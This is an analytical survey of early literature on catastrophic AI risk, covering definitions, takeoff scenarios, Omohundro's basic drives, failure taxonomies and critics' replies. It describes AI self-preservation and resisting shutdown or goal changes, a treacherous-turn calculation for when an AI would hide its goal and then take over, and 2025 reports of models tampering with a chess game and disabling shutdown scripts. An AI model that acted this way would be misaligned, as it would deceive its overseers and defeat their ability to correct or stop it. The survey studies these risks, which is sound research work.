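# Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence: Classifications and Analytical Methods in the Early Literature

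## The problem the early researchers faced and the terms they used

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause very severe harm worldwide, either by pursuing goals that conflict with human survival or by serving malicious or careless people. The early literature runs from about 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on threats to humanity's existence, to about 2019, when Peter Scott and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a classification of AI failures. Researchers in this period had arguments, analogies and some methods borrowed from engineering, but almost no data.

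### The authors and the AI of their time

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces worry about AI risk back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could start an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) treats nearly all of this earlier thought as speculation. It dates the change to the 2000s, when a few writers began to model an advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and to reason about it with decision theory and Bayesian probability.

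Many of these writers worked at small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, in 2000. It first aimed to build safe advanced AI and later turned to the dangers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, as did David Denkenberger. Denkenberger's co-author Alexey Turchin listed his affiliation as the Science for Life Extension Foundation.

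The early researchers were a small enough group that they commented on one another's drafts. Barrett and Baum thanked Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, among others, for comments on theirs, and Turchin and Denkenberger thanked Yampolskiy and Baum for ideas. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, though its members also had disputes. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at book length over how suddenly a self-improving AI could surpass everyone else.

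The machine they argued about did not exist. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that researchers had tried for half a century to build a program that could learn and improve itself indefinitely, and had consistently failed. The hope had even acquired a label, the "bootstrap fallacy". Ten years later, Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, chose as their example of recent progress Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

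AI progress sped up after 2012, when better hardware let researchers train deep neural networks, many-layered computing systems that learn from examples. Burden and colleagues recount that these networks learned to recognise images well, play most Atari games at human level, and beat world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2. Nearly all of these systems still did only one kind of task. Language models were the exception, but they came too late to shape this literature.

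### An event without precedent

Ordinary risk analysis starts from a record of failures. An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate by counting the failures and the hours all the pumps ran. Early researchers had no such record for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans, because no such AI existed.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that humanity could not wait for data on such risks, because a disaster that ends humanity or permanently cripples it allows no second attempt. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, over many disasters that left survivors. Institutions and instincts shaped by those smaller dangers may also mislead, because nobody has witnessed an existential disaster. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

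Without frequencies, Bostrom used subjective probability, a person's best estimate given what is known at the time. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it could not be sure. Subjective probability is a reasonable guide to decisions, since people must make them with the knowledge they have. It also makes a claim of risk hard to refute, because the claim may have been right for its time even if no catastrophe comes.

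Humanity's long record of survival may make extinction seem less likely than it is, because no observers live on a planet where a disaster has wiped out all life. Bostrom raised this possible bias, called an observation selection effect, but did not say how large it was. He also suspected that films and novels make dramatic futures seem more likely than dull ones. People may underrate the risk of sudden human extinction because it makes a poor plot for a film.

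Early numerical estimates of the risk had little support, including Bostrom's. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and called this a subjective opinion. The figure covered all causes, including nuclear war and nanotechnology, and he gave no separate estimate for AI. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among possible sudden extinctions, in a rough ranking by likelihood that he offered as a basis for discussion. Two decades later, Vold and Harris wrote that arguments about unprecedented events have to be theoretical, and that estimates of when or how such events might occur cannot be checked against experience.

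Barrett and Baum were more hopeful about method. They argued that an AI catastrophe would still be a chain of events and conditions in which people interact with technology they have made, and that risk analysts have long studied such chains, for instance in nuclear power plants. The analogy is sound for the structure of the problem but much weaker for estimating probabilities, because a nuclear analyst can test a valve, while no part of a self-improving AI was available for testing. Barrett and Baum accepted this limitation, diagramming the structure and leaving the probabilities for later work.

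### What counts as a catastrophe

Two terms dominate the literature, and authors drew the boundaries of both differently.

Bostrom defined existential risk using a grid that classifies harms by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Victims can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while terminal harms include irreversible crippling as well as death. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept this broad definition, describing existential risks as those that threaten humanity's entire future.

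Scholars disagree about whether others used the term so broadly. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Émile Torres judged that writers more often meant human extinction alone. Vold and Harris looked for scholars who use that narrow definition and found only one. Both can be right if people use the term loosely to mean extinction but define it more broadly when pressed.

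A global catastrophic risk is usually the wider category, a risk of very severe harm on a world scale. According to the web page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book of essays edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, a pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if it spares some region of the world, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need yet for an exact cut-off. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, took the higher figures as the working definition.

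Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, used the same term for far more severe outcomes, counting only human extinction or the end of civilisation. They set aside lesser damage to humanity's potential and "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Barrett and Baum declined to define a major global catastrophe, on the ground that the definition depends on contested moral questions, such as the value of distant generations and of the AI itself. Their one exception was to specify that, in their model, humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe.

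Suppose an AI takes control of the world, kills nobody, keeps everyone fed and comfortable, and never again lets humanity direct its own development. By Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe because humanity has permanently lost most of its potential. It scores zero on the 2008 book's measure, which is the number of deaths. Turchin and Denkenberger would exclude it if what remains can still be called a civilisation. Barrett and Baum do not count the takeover alone as a catastrophe, and users of their model must judge the rest of the scenario.

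The ranking reverses if the AI is a narrow piece of malicious software that kills 20 million people before the world recovers. That outcome meets the 2008 threshold but not Bostrom's. The definitions therefore cannot be ordered from lax to strict, and readers cannot compare two authors' estimates of "catastrophic risk" without knowing which outcomes each had in mind.

### The course of events that most authors assumed

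Most of this work drew on one account of how an AI catastrophe would happen, which developed from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated a version of this account as his "default" scenario and the most likely one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented its best-known version, and Barrett and Baum set it out in five steps.

1. People create a seed AI, a first AI able to start improving its own design. It might be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, but it need not be. Bostrom allowed for a system that is worse than humans at most things and has a special talent for programming and AI research.

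2. The seed AI begins recursive self-improvement: it creates a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. Barrett and Baum included improvements to hardware as well as software. The rise that follows is the takeoff. A "hard" takeoff is too fast for humans to intervene, and a "soft" one is slow enough. Turchin and Denkenberger put a hard takeoff at days or weeks, but the dividing line is the chance to intervene and not a fixed number of days.

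3. The takeoff ends in one or more superintelligences, AIs much more intelligent than humans in all respects.

4. A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a lead, in technology and other resources, large enough to allow "complete world domination".

5. The superintelligence uses that advantage in a way that causes a catastrophe. It need not bear any malice. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

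Self-improvement in the second step means more than getting better with practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, improved by repeatedly playing against itself. Vold and Harris cite it as a small illustration of self-improvement, but add that it could not have started an intelligence explosion because it lacked both a decisive advantage in a relevant field and enough power to change the world outside its games.

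The third step, which concerns intelligence, is easy to confuse with the fourth, which concerns power. Vold and Harris combine the two by defining a superintelligence as already having a "decisive strategic advantage" over human intelligence, using that phrase more loosely than Bostrom did. Barrett and Baum distinguished intelligence from power for a practical reason. If a very intelligent AI can still lack the means to dominate, people may be able to confine it or use other AIs to hold it in check. Yudkowsky had already separated the fourth step from the fifth, the use of that power. His self-improving AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", but whether a benevolent AI would choose to use it remained an open question.

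Each step depends on the one before, so a break anywhere in the chain prevents this particular catastrophe, though not others. Turchin and Denkenberger used the story as a baseline for comparing alternatives and divided it into ages of narrow, young and mature AI. They added the young AI, which is slightly more capable than humans and already improving itself, but still has to fight for its survival. Such an AI could do enormous damage before it came near world domination, and a narrow AI could do so with no takeoff at all. Barrett and Baum thought it far from certain that anyone would ever build a superintelligence, but considered the analysis justified because the stakes were so high.

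### Four tools, four questions

The researchers studied this story and its rivals with four tools: classifications, scenarios, fault trees and expert probabilities. A classification sorts one danger, such as an AI escaping its operators' control, among others by stated criteria, such as how powerful the AI is or who is at fault. An empty place in the scheme may point to a danger that everyone has missed. A scenario follows one AI from its laboratory to the outside world. It can expose a step that makes no sense, but a coherent story may still be unlikely. A fault tree starts from the escape and works back to its possible causes, separating those that must occur together from those that suffice alone, so that a planner can see where a safeguard would prevent the escape. An expert probability is an estimate of how likely the escape is, based on somebody's judgement because there is no record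 of failures. Turchin and Denkenberger deliberately limited themselves to classification. They reasoned that a Bayesian needs the full range of plausible hypotheses before weighing any of them, and they left the weighing to future work.

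## Why advanced AI was thought to endanger humanity

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion explains how an AI might become very powerful, but not why it would do harm if nobody had built it to. Between 1965 and 2014, Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro contributed parts of a fuller argument, which has six premises.

1. Capability: people may build an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are.
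2. Power: such an AI could defeat human attempts to stop it.
3. Orthogonality: intelligence does not determine goals, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any final goal.
4. Instrumental convergence: almost any final goal gives an AI reasons to stay in operation, protect that goal from change and acquire resources.
5. Misspecification: designers are likely to give the AI a goal that differs from what they really want.
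6. Concealment: an AI with such a goal may behave well until it is strong enough to get its way.

If all six hold, an advanced AI would probably take control of things that people need to live, and its designers would discover the fault too late to correct it. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) broke Bostrom's version into a similar set of seven propositions. On his reading, the threat comes from an AI whose power predictably rises but whose goals nobody can predict.

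### Where the premises came from

The capability premise is the oldest. It is based on Good's (1965) claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines. The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long it would take to build, so a book excerpt on Gizmodo is too generous in calling it a simple and elegant proof.

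Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often leave out. Most of the later argument concerns why the machine might not be docile.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, added the idea of a threshold, drawn from the first nuclear reactor. A nuclear chain reaction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself likewise leads to k more. If k is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k) improvements, which is about 1,667 when k is 0.9994. When k is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Yudkowsky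 used these values to argue that a small change in design could make the difference between a modest gain and an explosion, and that slow progress beforehand would be no reassurance. However, he had no measurement of k for any AI, and k would fall if the easy improvements ran out.

He also thought that people underestimate the power premise. The word "intelligence" makes them think of a clever professor, who may be poor and easily outvoted, but he thought the better comparison was between humans and mice. He argued that guns and money do not offset intelligence, because intelligence produced them. The researcher Kaj Sotala was more specific about the advantages in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010). Sotala pointed out that an AI could run on faster hardware, remove biases from its own reasoning and copy itself, so that humanity might face something closer to a well-coordinated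 society than a lone genius. He cited estimates of about 10¹¹ operations per second for the human brain and 10⁴⁰ for the theoretical limit of a computer. Those figures show that much faster minds are physically possible, but his short paper relied mainly on analogy to argue that speed would give an AI control over people.

Yudkowsky warned chiefly against imagining an AI as a kind of person. He described an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects said that God can attend to many things at once but retold stories as if God handled one task at a time. A separate group made the same mistake about Uncomp, a fictional supercomputer, but to a lesser degree. People who know that an AI is not human may therefore still predict its behaviour by asking what they would do in its place.

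Yudkowsky used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of predicting what an AI will do from its abilities alone, without asking whether it has a motive. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He found the same mistake in the claim that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would, and in the claim that it could cure diseases and therefore would.

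*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the two premises that fill this gap. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that Bostrom relies on final goals that are stable and override everything else, and that he claims only that an AI could have such goals. The thesis therefore implies that a very intelligent AI need not be kind, but the probability that the AIs people build will have bad goals has to come from the misspecification premise.

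Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. In an earlier post, Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) found a third, unstated thesis in Bostrom's paper, that the intermediate goals useful for almost any final goal are not benign. This thesis connects convergence to danger. The convergence thesis comes close to generalising about all possible minds, which Yudkowsky had urged his readers not to do. Bostrom's defence is that the generalisation rests on the relation between ends and means, which would hold even for a mind nothing like a human one.

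The premise that an AI might conceal a harmful goal comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where he called the danger a "treacherous turn". In this scenario, the AI cooperates while it is weak so that its operators won't change or stop it. Once it is strong enough to overcome them, it stops cooperating without warning.

### The chess-playing robot

Omohundro (2008) illustrated the argument with a robot built only to play chess, which he claimed would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that arises from pursuing almost any goal, whether or not a programmer put it there. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compared such a robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

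The robot chooses whatever action leads to the most chess wins. A faster algorithm would help it in every later game, so improving itself is one of the most valuable things it can do. This step depends on the capability premise. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by denying the robot access to its own code, because a capable system could build a second program to do the new calculations, or add a layer of software on top of its existing code and modify that layer.

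Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and its owners decide that it should play checkers too. The robot expects to win 1,000 more games of chess if it is left unchanged, but only 500 if it has to divide its time. It judges the change by its present goal, which gives checkers no value, so it expects to lose 500 wins and tries to prevent the change. This step of the argument depends on instrumental convergence. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, describes other measures that would protect the robot's goal and data, such as storing copies in different places and learning to detect deception.

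The robot's owners may now try to unplug it. A page on Self-Aware Systems explains that the robot will act to stop them, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it cannot win games while unplugged. Convergence explains why the robot would resist, but it would succeed only if the power premise also holds.

The chess robot also gains by acquiring more computers and energy. Its goal doesn't account for the people who were using them, and according to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence would not change that. The misspecification premise explains this omission. The owners wanted a good chess opponent in an otherwise unchanged world, but they specified only the part about chess.

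The robot would conceal all this for as long as it expected to win more games by behaving well than by resisting openly. Let W be the number of games it expects to win if it keeps running. If it resists, it succeeds with probability p and otherwise the owners switch it off for good, so resistance yields pW expected wins. If it behaves well, the owners leave it running with probability q, so good behaviour yields qW. The robot therefore resists when p is greater than q. W cancels out, so the result would be the same for a robot that collected stamps. While the robot is weak, p is small and it behaves well. As it grows stronger, p rises past q and it starts to resist, although its goal has not changed. Until then it acts just as a harmless robot would, so its owners learn nothing about its goal by watching it.

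This reasoning assumes that the robot maximises a single quantity and understands its own situation. Omohundro defended the first assumption with the expected utility theorem, a result in economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources travelling in circles, and others can exploit it. To avoid every such loss, it must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, a numerical scale that ranks outcomes. He expected self-improving AIs to remove such inconsistencies. But the theorem puts almost no limit on what the function can reward, so a consistent agent can still be indifferent to whether it continues to run. The drives follow only if the function also rewards results in the outside world over a long period.

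Omohundro knew that the content of the utility function matters. If a programmer tells the robot to maximise the number in an internal register that counts its wins, the robot can increase the number without ever playing. He also described unusual cases where an agent would change its own goal, for example by adding a desire for revenge and revealing it to deter an attacker.

Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research group at Utrecht University, objected to the second assumption, that the robot understands its own situation. In *The Fantasies around "Basic AI Drives"* (2018), the group argued that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, which have no representation of a plug or an owner. Omohundro overreached when he told a conference that his claims covered almost every sufficiently powerful version of the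 systems discussed there. His claims do cover an AI whose model of the world includes itself, and most of the early authors were writing about such AIs.

### The first lists of failures

Writers who accepted some version of this argument began to sort the ways an AI project could go wrong. Bostrom's 2002 paper, written before most of the premises had names, already described an AI with great power and a faulty goal. Bostrom divided existential risks from all causes into four groups, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. He compared outcomes with "posthumanity", a future in which people have used technology to go far beyond present human abilities.

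- In a bang, a sudden disaster or a deliberate act destroys intelligent life that began on Earth.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but a very narrow and undesirable one.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation develops and then gradually loses almost everything people value.

AI appears in more than one of Bostrom's groups. A badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is a bang. If it takes over and puts a faulty goal into effect in a world that still contains some kind of advanced life, the outcome is a shriek, which Bostrom called "flawed superintelligence". The absence of AI can also be a disaster in this scheme. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, *Existential risk*, a crunch may occur because technology stalls before anyone creates a superintelligence.

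The same programming error can therefore lead to a bang or a shriek, depending on who or what is left afterwards, so the scheme helps compare how much humanity loses but does little to help an engineer find the error.

Yudkowsky informally divided failed attempts to build a friendly AI into philosophical and technical failures. In a philosophical failure, designers build the wrong thing, so that success would not help anyone. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its designers think it does. His example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, or some other favourite political system. The programmer has a goal, such as human happiness, and a factual belief that the system will achieve it. Because he programs in the system rather than the goal, the AI cannot drop the system when the belief turns out to be false.

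Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story that he admitted may be apocryphal. Researchers train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then sorts 100 new photographs perfectly, but fails when the army tries it. The photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks.

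By 2014 Bostrom was sorting failures by what the AI does. In *Superintelligence* he called a failure "malignant" if it causes an existential catastrophe and so leaves no chance to try again. A project must first succeed at a good deal to fail this way, because a feeble AI cannot cause such a catastrophe.

One malignant failure is perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its designers never intended. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its designers ruled that out and told it to make people happy instead, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Designers can rule out each unwanted solution they identify, but a more intelligent AI is better at finding others.

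In infrastructure profusion, the AI converts everything within reach into equipment for pursuing its goal. An early example was Bostrom's 2002 scenario of a mathematical superintelligence that turned the solar system into a calculator. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep building better instruments to check. This type of accident is based on the instrumental convergence premise. In Bostrom's third type, mind crime, the harm occurs inside the machine, where an AI might create and destroy great numbers of simulated minds that can suffer.

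### Can philosophical and technical failure be told apart?

Yudkowsky called the border between his two categories thin, and his main example falls into both. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that the trained network might respond to a tiny picture of a smiling face the same way it responds to a real one. A superintelligence that took its values from this network might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

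Yudkowsky classed this as a technical failure, since Hibbard wanted happy people and the code would reward something else. Suppose engineers repaired the network so that it counted only real human faces. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a 2011 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would then fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allows. The code would now do what its designers specified, but the result would still be terrible, so the remaining failure is philosophical.

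One way to tell a philosophical fault from a technical one is to compare what the AI does with what its designers wrote down. The fault is philosophical if the AI follows their specification and the result is bad, and technical if it departs from the specification. This test works when the specification exists separately from the finished program, as it does when a programmer writes a political system into an AI.

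The distinction between a system that learns the wrong thing and researchers who ask for the wrong thing breaks down when the system learns from examples. In the tank story, the researchers wanted the network to find tanks, but they trained it only to match the labels on their photographs, which it did perfectly. A critic can say that the network learned the wrong thing, or that the researchers asked for the wrong thing by choosing bad photographs. Both descriptions are true, and nothing in the network or the data shows which is better. The distinction is still useful for assigning work, because better testing might have exposed the tank error, but no amount of testing the code would tell a programmer whether communism makes people happy. Later authors gave the two failures separate places in a fault tree, although learning from examples, the most popular way of building AI, had already blurred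 the boundary between them.

### Would a more intelligent AI correct its own goal?

Critics found the smiley-face story absurd. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the story requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, developed this complaint into a general argument. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague, its searches stop early and its designers make mistakes. If it concluded that it should keep everyone on a dopamine drip, and its programmers protested that this must be the result of a design error, it could carry on only by treating its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore called this assumption the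 Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and thought that no coherent mind could hold it. He predicted that even a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to weigh many weak considerations together, as human brains do. He cited the seven billion human minds as working examples of this design and said there were none of the rigid, logical kind that the doomsday stories assume.

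The reply depends on the difference between a belief and a goal. An AI that knows it is fallible has reason to check its beliefs about how to reach its goal. When the programmers protest, it learns, if it did not already know, that they intended something else. This changes its behaviour only if its goal includes doing what they intended. Yudkowsky accused his critics of imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible person who reads the code and declines to follow it. In his view the code is the AI, so there is no separate reader to reject it.

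Loosemore answered that engineers could add code to compare each plan with the programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a good idea but warned that it could also fail, because an AI that maximises the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why an AI ordered to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking. His objection has merit, because a rule that forbids action without consent is different from a score to maximise, and Yudkowsky's example treats the rule as a score. But somebody still has to design that rule and ensure that it holds while the AI improves itself. Loosemore showed that a safer design is conceivable, but not that a badly designed AI would adopt it, since knowing that its goals conflict with its makers' intentions does not give it a motive to follow those intentions.

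Other optimists expected good behaviour to come from intelligence itself. In 2007, Hall thought that machines could develop better morals than their makers. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that cooperation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so intelligent agents would converge on ethical behaviour. His argument uses instrumental convergence, an idea the pessimists relied on, to support the opposite conclusion. It is persuasive for parties of similar strength but weakest in the case that worried Bostrom, in which an AI has a decisive strategic advantage. An AI has instrumental reasons to cooperate only as long as others can help or hurt it, and an AI with that advantage would no longer need them.

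### Benthall's objection to self-improvement

Benthall attacked the capability premise. Bostrom had described the growth of intelligence, I, as effort divided by resistance:

dI/dt = O/R

O is optimisation power, the effort put into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. An AI that works on itself contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, so O = αI + β, where β is the contribution of outside researchers. If R is a constant k, intelligence grows exponentially at the rate α/k, which is the mathematical form of the intelligence explosion.

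Benthall asked what happens if improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If recalcitrance, like effort, rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement approaches a constant, and intelligence grows steadily instead of exploding. In an intermediate case, where effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance to the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth but still accelerates.

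Benthall argued that recalcitrance is high by examining prediction, a skill that nearly every other skill requires. He modelled the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with prior probabilities for its hypotheses and revises them as data arrive. This reasoner can improve in four ways.

| What the AI improves | What limits the improvement, according to Benthall |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | It cannot do better than a perfect calculation |
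| Speed of its calculations | The hardware it runs on |
| Prior probabilities | It has no intelligent way to change them without data |
| Data | No fixed limit, but it must collect them from the world |

An AI that only rewrites its own code would therefore soon run out of improvements to make. Benthall concluded that regulators of data storage and computing hardware might matter more to the future of AI than algorithm designers, and that many competing systems were more likely than a single dominant one.

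The argument works well against an AI that becomes omniscient by reasoning in isolation, but less well against the usual account of an intelligence explosion. A limit restrains growth only when a system gets near it, and Benthall did not estimate how far from perfect calculation a human-level AI would start. By Sotala's figures, hardware could improve by a factor of 10²⁹ before reaching physical limits. An AI connected to the outside world could also buy or steal what it lacked. Sotala cited one study that put the largest networks of hijacked computers at 350,000 machines. Benthall accepted that the cost of getting data and hardware depends on the AI's surroundings, and he did not claim to have ruled out an explosion.

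An explosion also does not have to continue for ever. Muehlhauser (2012), answering a similar objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Steady growth at a high enough rate would do that, but neither Bostrom's equation nor Benthall's has units from which to work out the rate. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from the intelligence it has already gained. The two sides disagreed about how large these returns would be, and nobody had measured them.

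### Evidence from working systems

By 2025 researchers could test parts of the argument on real AIs. That May, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a program that uses its Gemini language models to write and improve algorithms. AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by about 1%. An AI had helped to build its own successor, as Good imagined, but people chose the problem, and a single gain of this size is weak evidence of how much further rounds would gain.

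In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a strong chess program. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game instead of playing it. This is a small perverse instantiation of the goal they were given. The models could easily have explained the rules of chess, so their behavior counts against Hibbard's view that an intelligent AI would not make such a mistake.

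Evidence for a drive towards self-protection is harder to interpret. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some cases after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined an early version of the experiment that year. When they told the models plainly that obeying the shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a settled aim to stay switched on.

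## Classifying dangerous AI by when and why it became dangerous

Bostrom and Yudkowsky listed the mistakes of well-meaning designers. Their lists left out people who deliberately build a harmful AI and hackers who alter a harmless one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, tried to include them by asking how a dangerous AI became dangerous. The paper appeared in a conference's workshop proceedings in 2016 and was, to his knowledge, the first systematic classification of these pathways. He thought the pathway best known from films, in which a robot becomes self-aware and rebels, was probably the least likely.

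### The eight pathways

Yampolskiy sorted dangerous AIs by when they acquired their dangerous properties, before or after deployment, and by what caused those properties. Three causes are external: deliberate human action, human mistakes, and the AI's surroundings. The fourth, "independently", is internal and covers changes the AI makes to itself. Two times and four causes give eight cells, which he lettered a to h. The examples in this table are his.

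| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) A military builds robot soldiers or cyber weapons | (b) A hacker reverses a sign in the code, and an AI meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases |
| By mistake | (c) Designers give the AI goals that conflict with human values | (d) The AI mishears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" |
| Environment | (e) People extract a complete AI from an alien radio signal | (f) A cosmic ray flips the one bit that makes the AI friendly |
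| Independently | (g) A seed AI becomes independent while improving itself and pursues its own goals | (h) A superhuman AI passes every test for years, then takes over |

The grid classifies an AI by its history, which its behaviour may not reveal. The AI with the reversed sign in cell b would belong in cell c if a programmer had typed the wrong sign during development, and in cell f if a cosmic ray had changed it later. The code and the harm would be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Tests before release could catch the programmer's mistake but not a later hack. Neither tests nor passwords stop cosmic rays, so protecting against them requires error-correcting memory. The distinction can therefore help people prevent further failures, if they can find out how the earlier one happened.

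The grid does not classify dangers by severity. Cell h contains both an AI that takes over the world and IBM's Watson, which learned to swear from bad data. Yampolskiy also included competition for jobs as a mild danger. Turchin and Denkenberger later built a finer grid that also records how powerful the AI is.

A smaller problem is that robot soldiers, his main example in cell a, fit his definition of the subject poorly. He borrowed Bostrom's term "artificial intelligence hazard", which means a danger that comes mainly from a program's sophistication and not from the equipment it initially controls, but much of the danger from robot soldiers comes from their weapons.

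### Why he feared deliberate harm most

Yampolskiy attached no probabilities to the cells and made only scattered remarks about likelihood. He called design mistakes probably the most talked-about source of trouble, which describes researchers' attention to them rather than their likelihood. He expected people to design or evolve most advanced software and rarely find it ready-made, as cell e describes. Errors caused by cosmic rays are rare, but he argued that designers should still consider them because the probability is not zero. He also thought that growing a seed AI through recursive self-improvement was one of the most likely ways to create a superintelligence. That makes the "independently" row important, but it does not indicate how often such an AI would turn out dangerous.

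He argued much more firmly that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can include every other type of fault. A saboteur can plant a bug, choose a bad goal and remove the off switch, while an accident usually involves only some of these faults.

The argument also let him avoid a dispute with Loosemore and Waser, who had argued that the feared faults depended on how engineers built an AI and might never appear in a real one. Yampolskiy replied that this does not reassure us when the engineers want the faults. He was right, because an AI with Loosemore's safeguard, which checks each plan against the programmers' intentions, would still serve programmers who intended murder.

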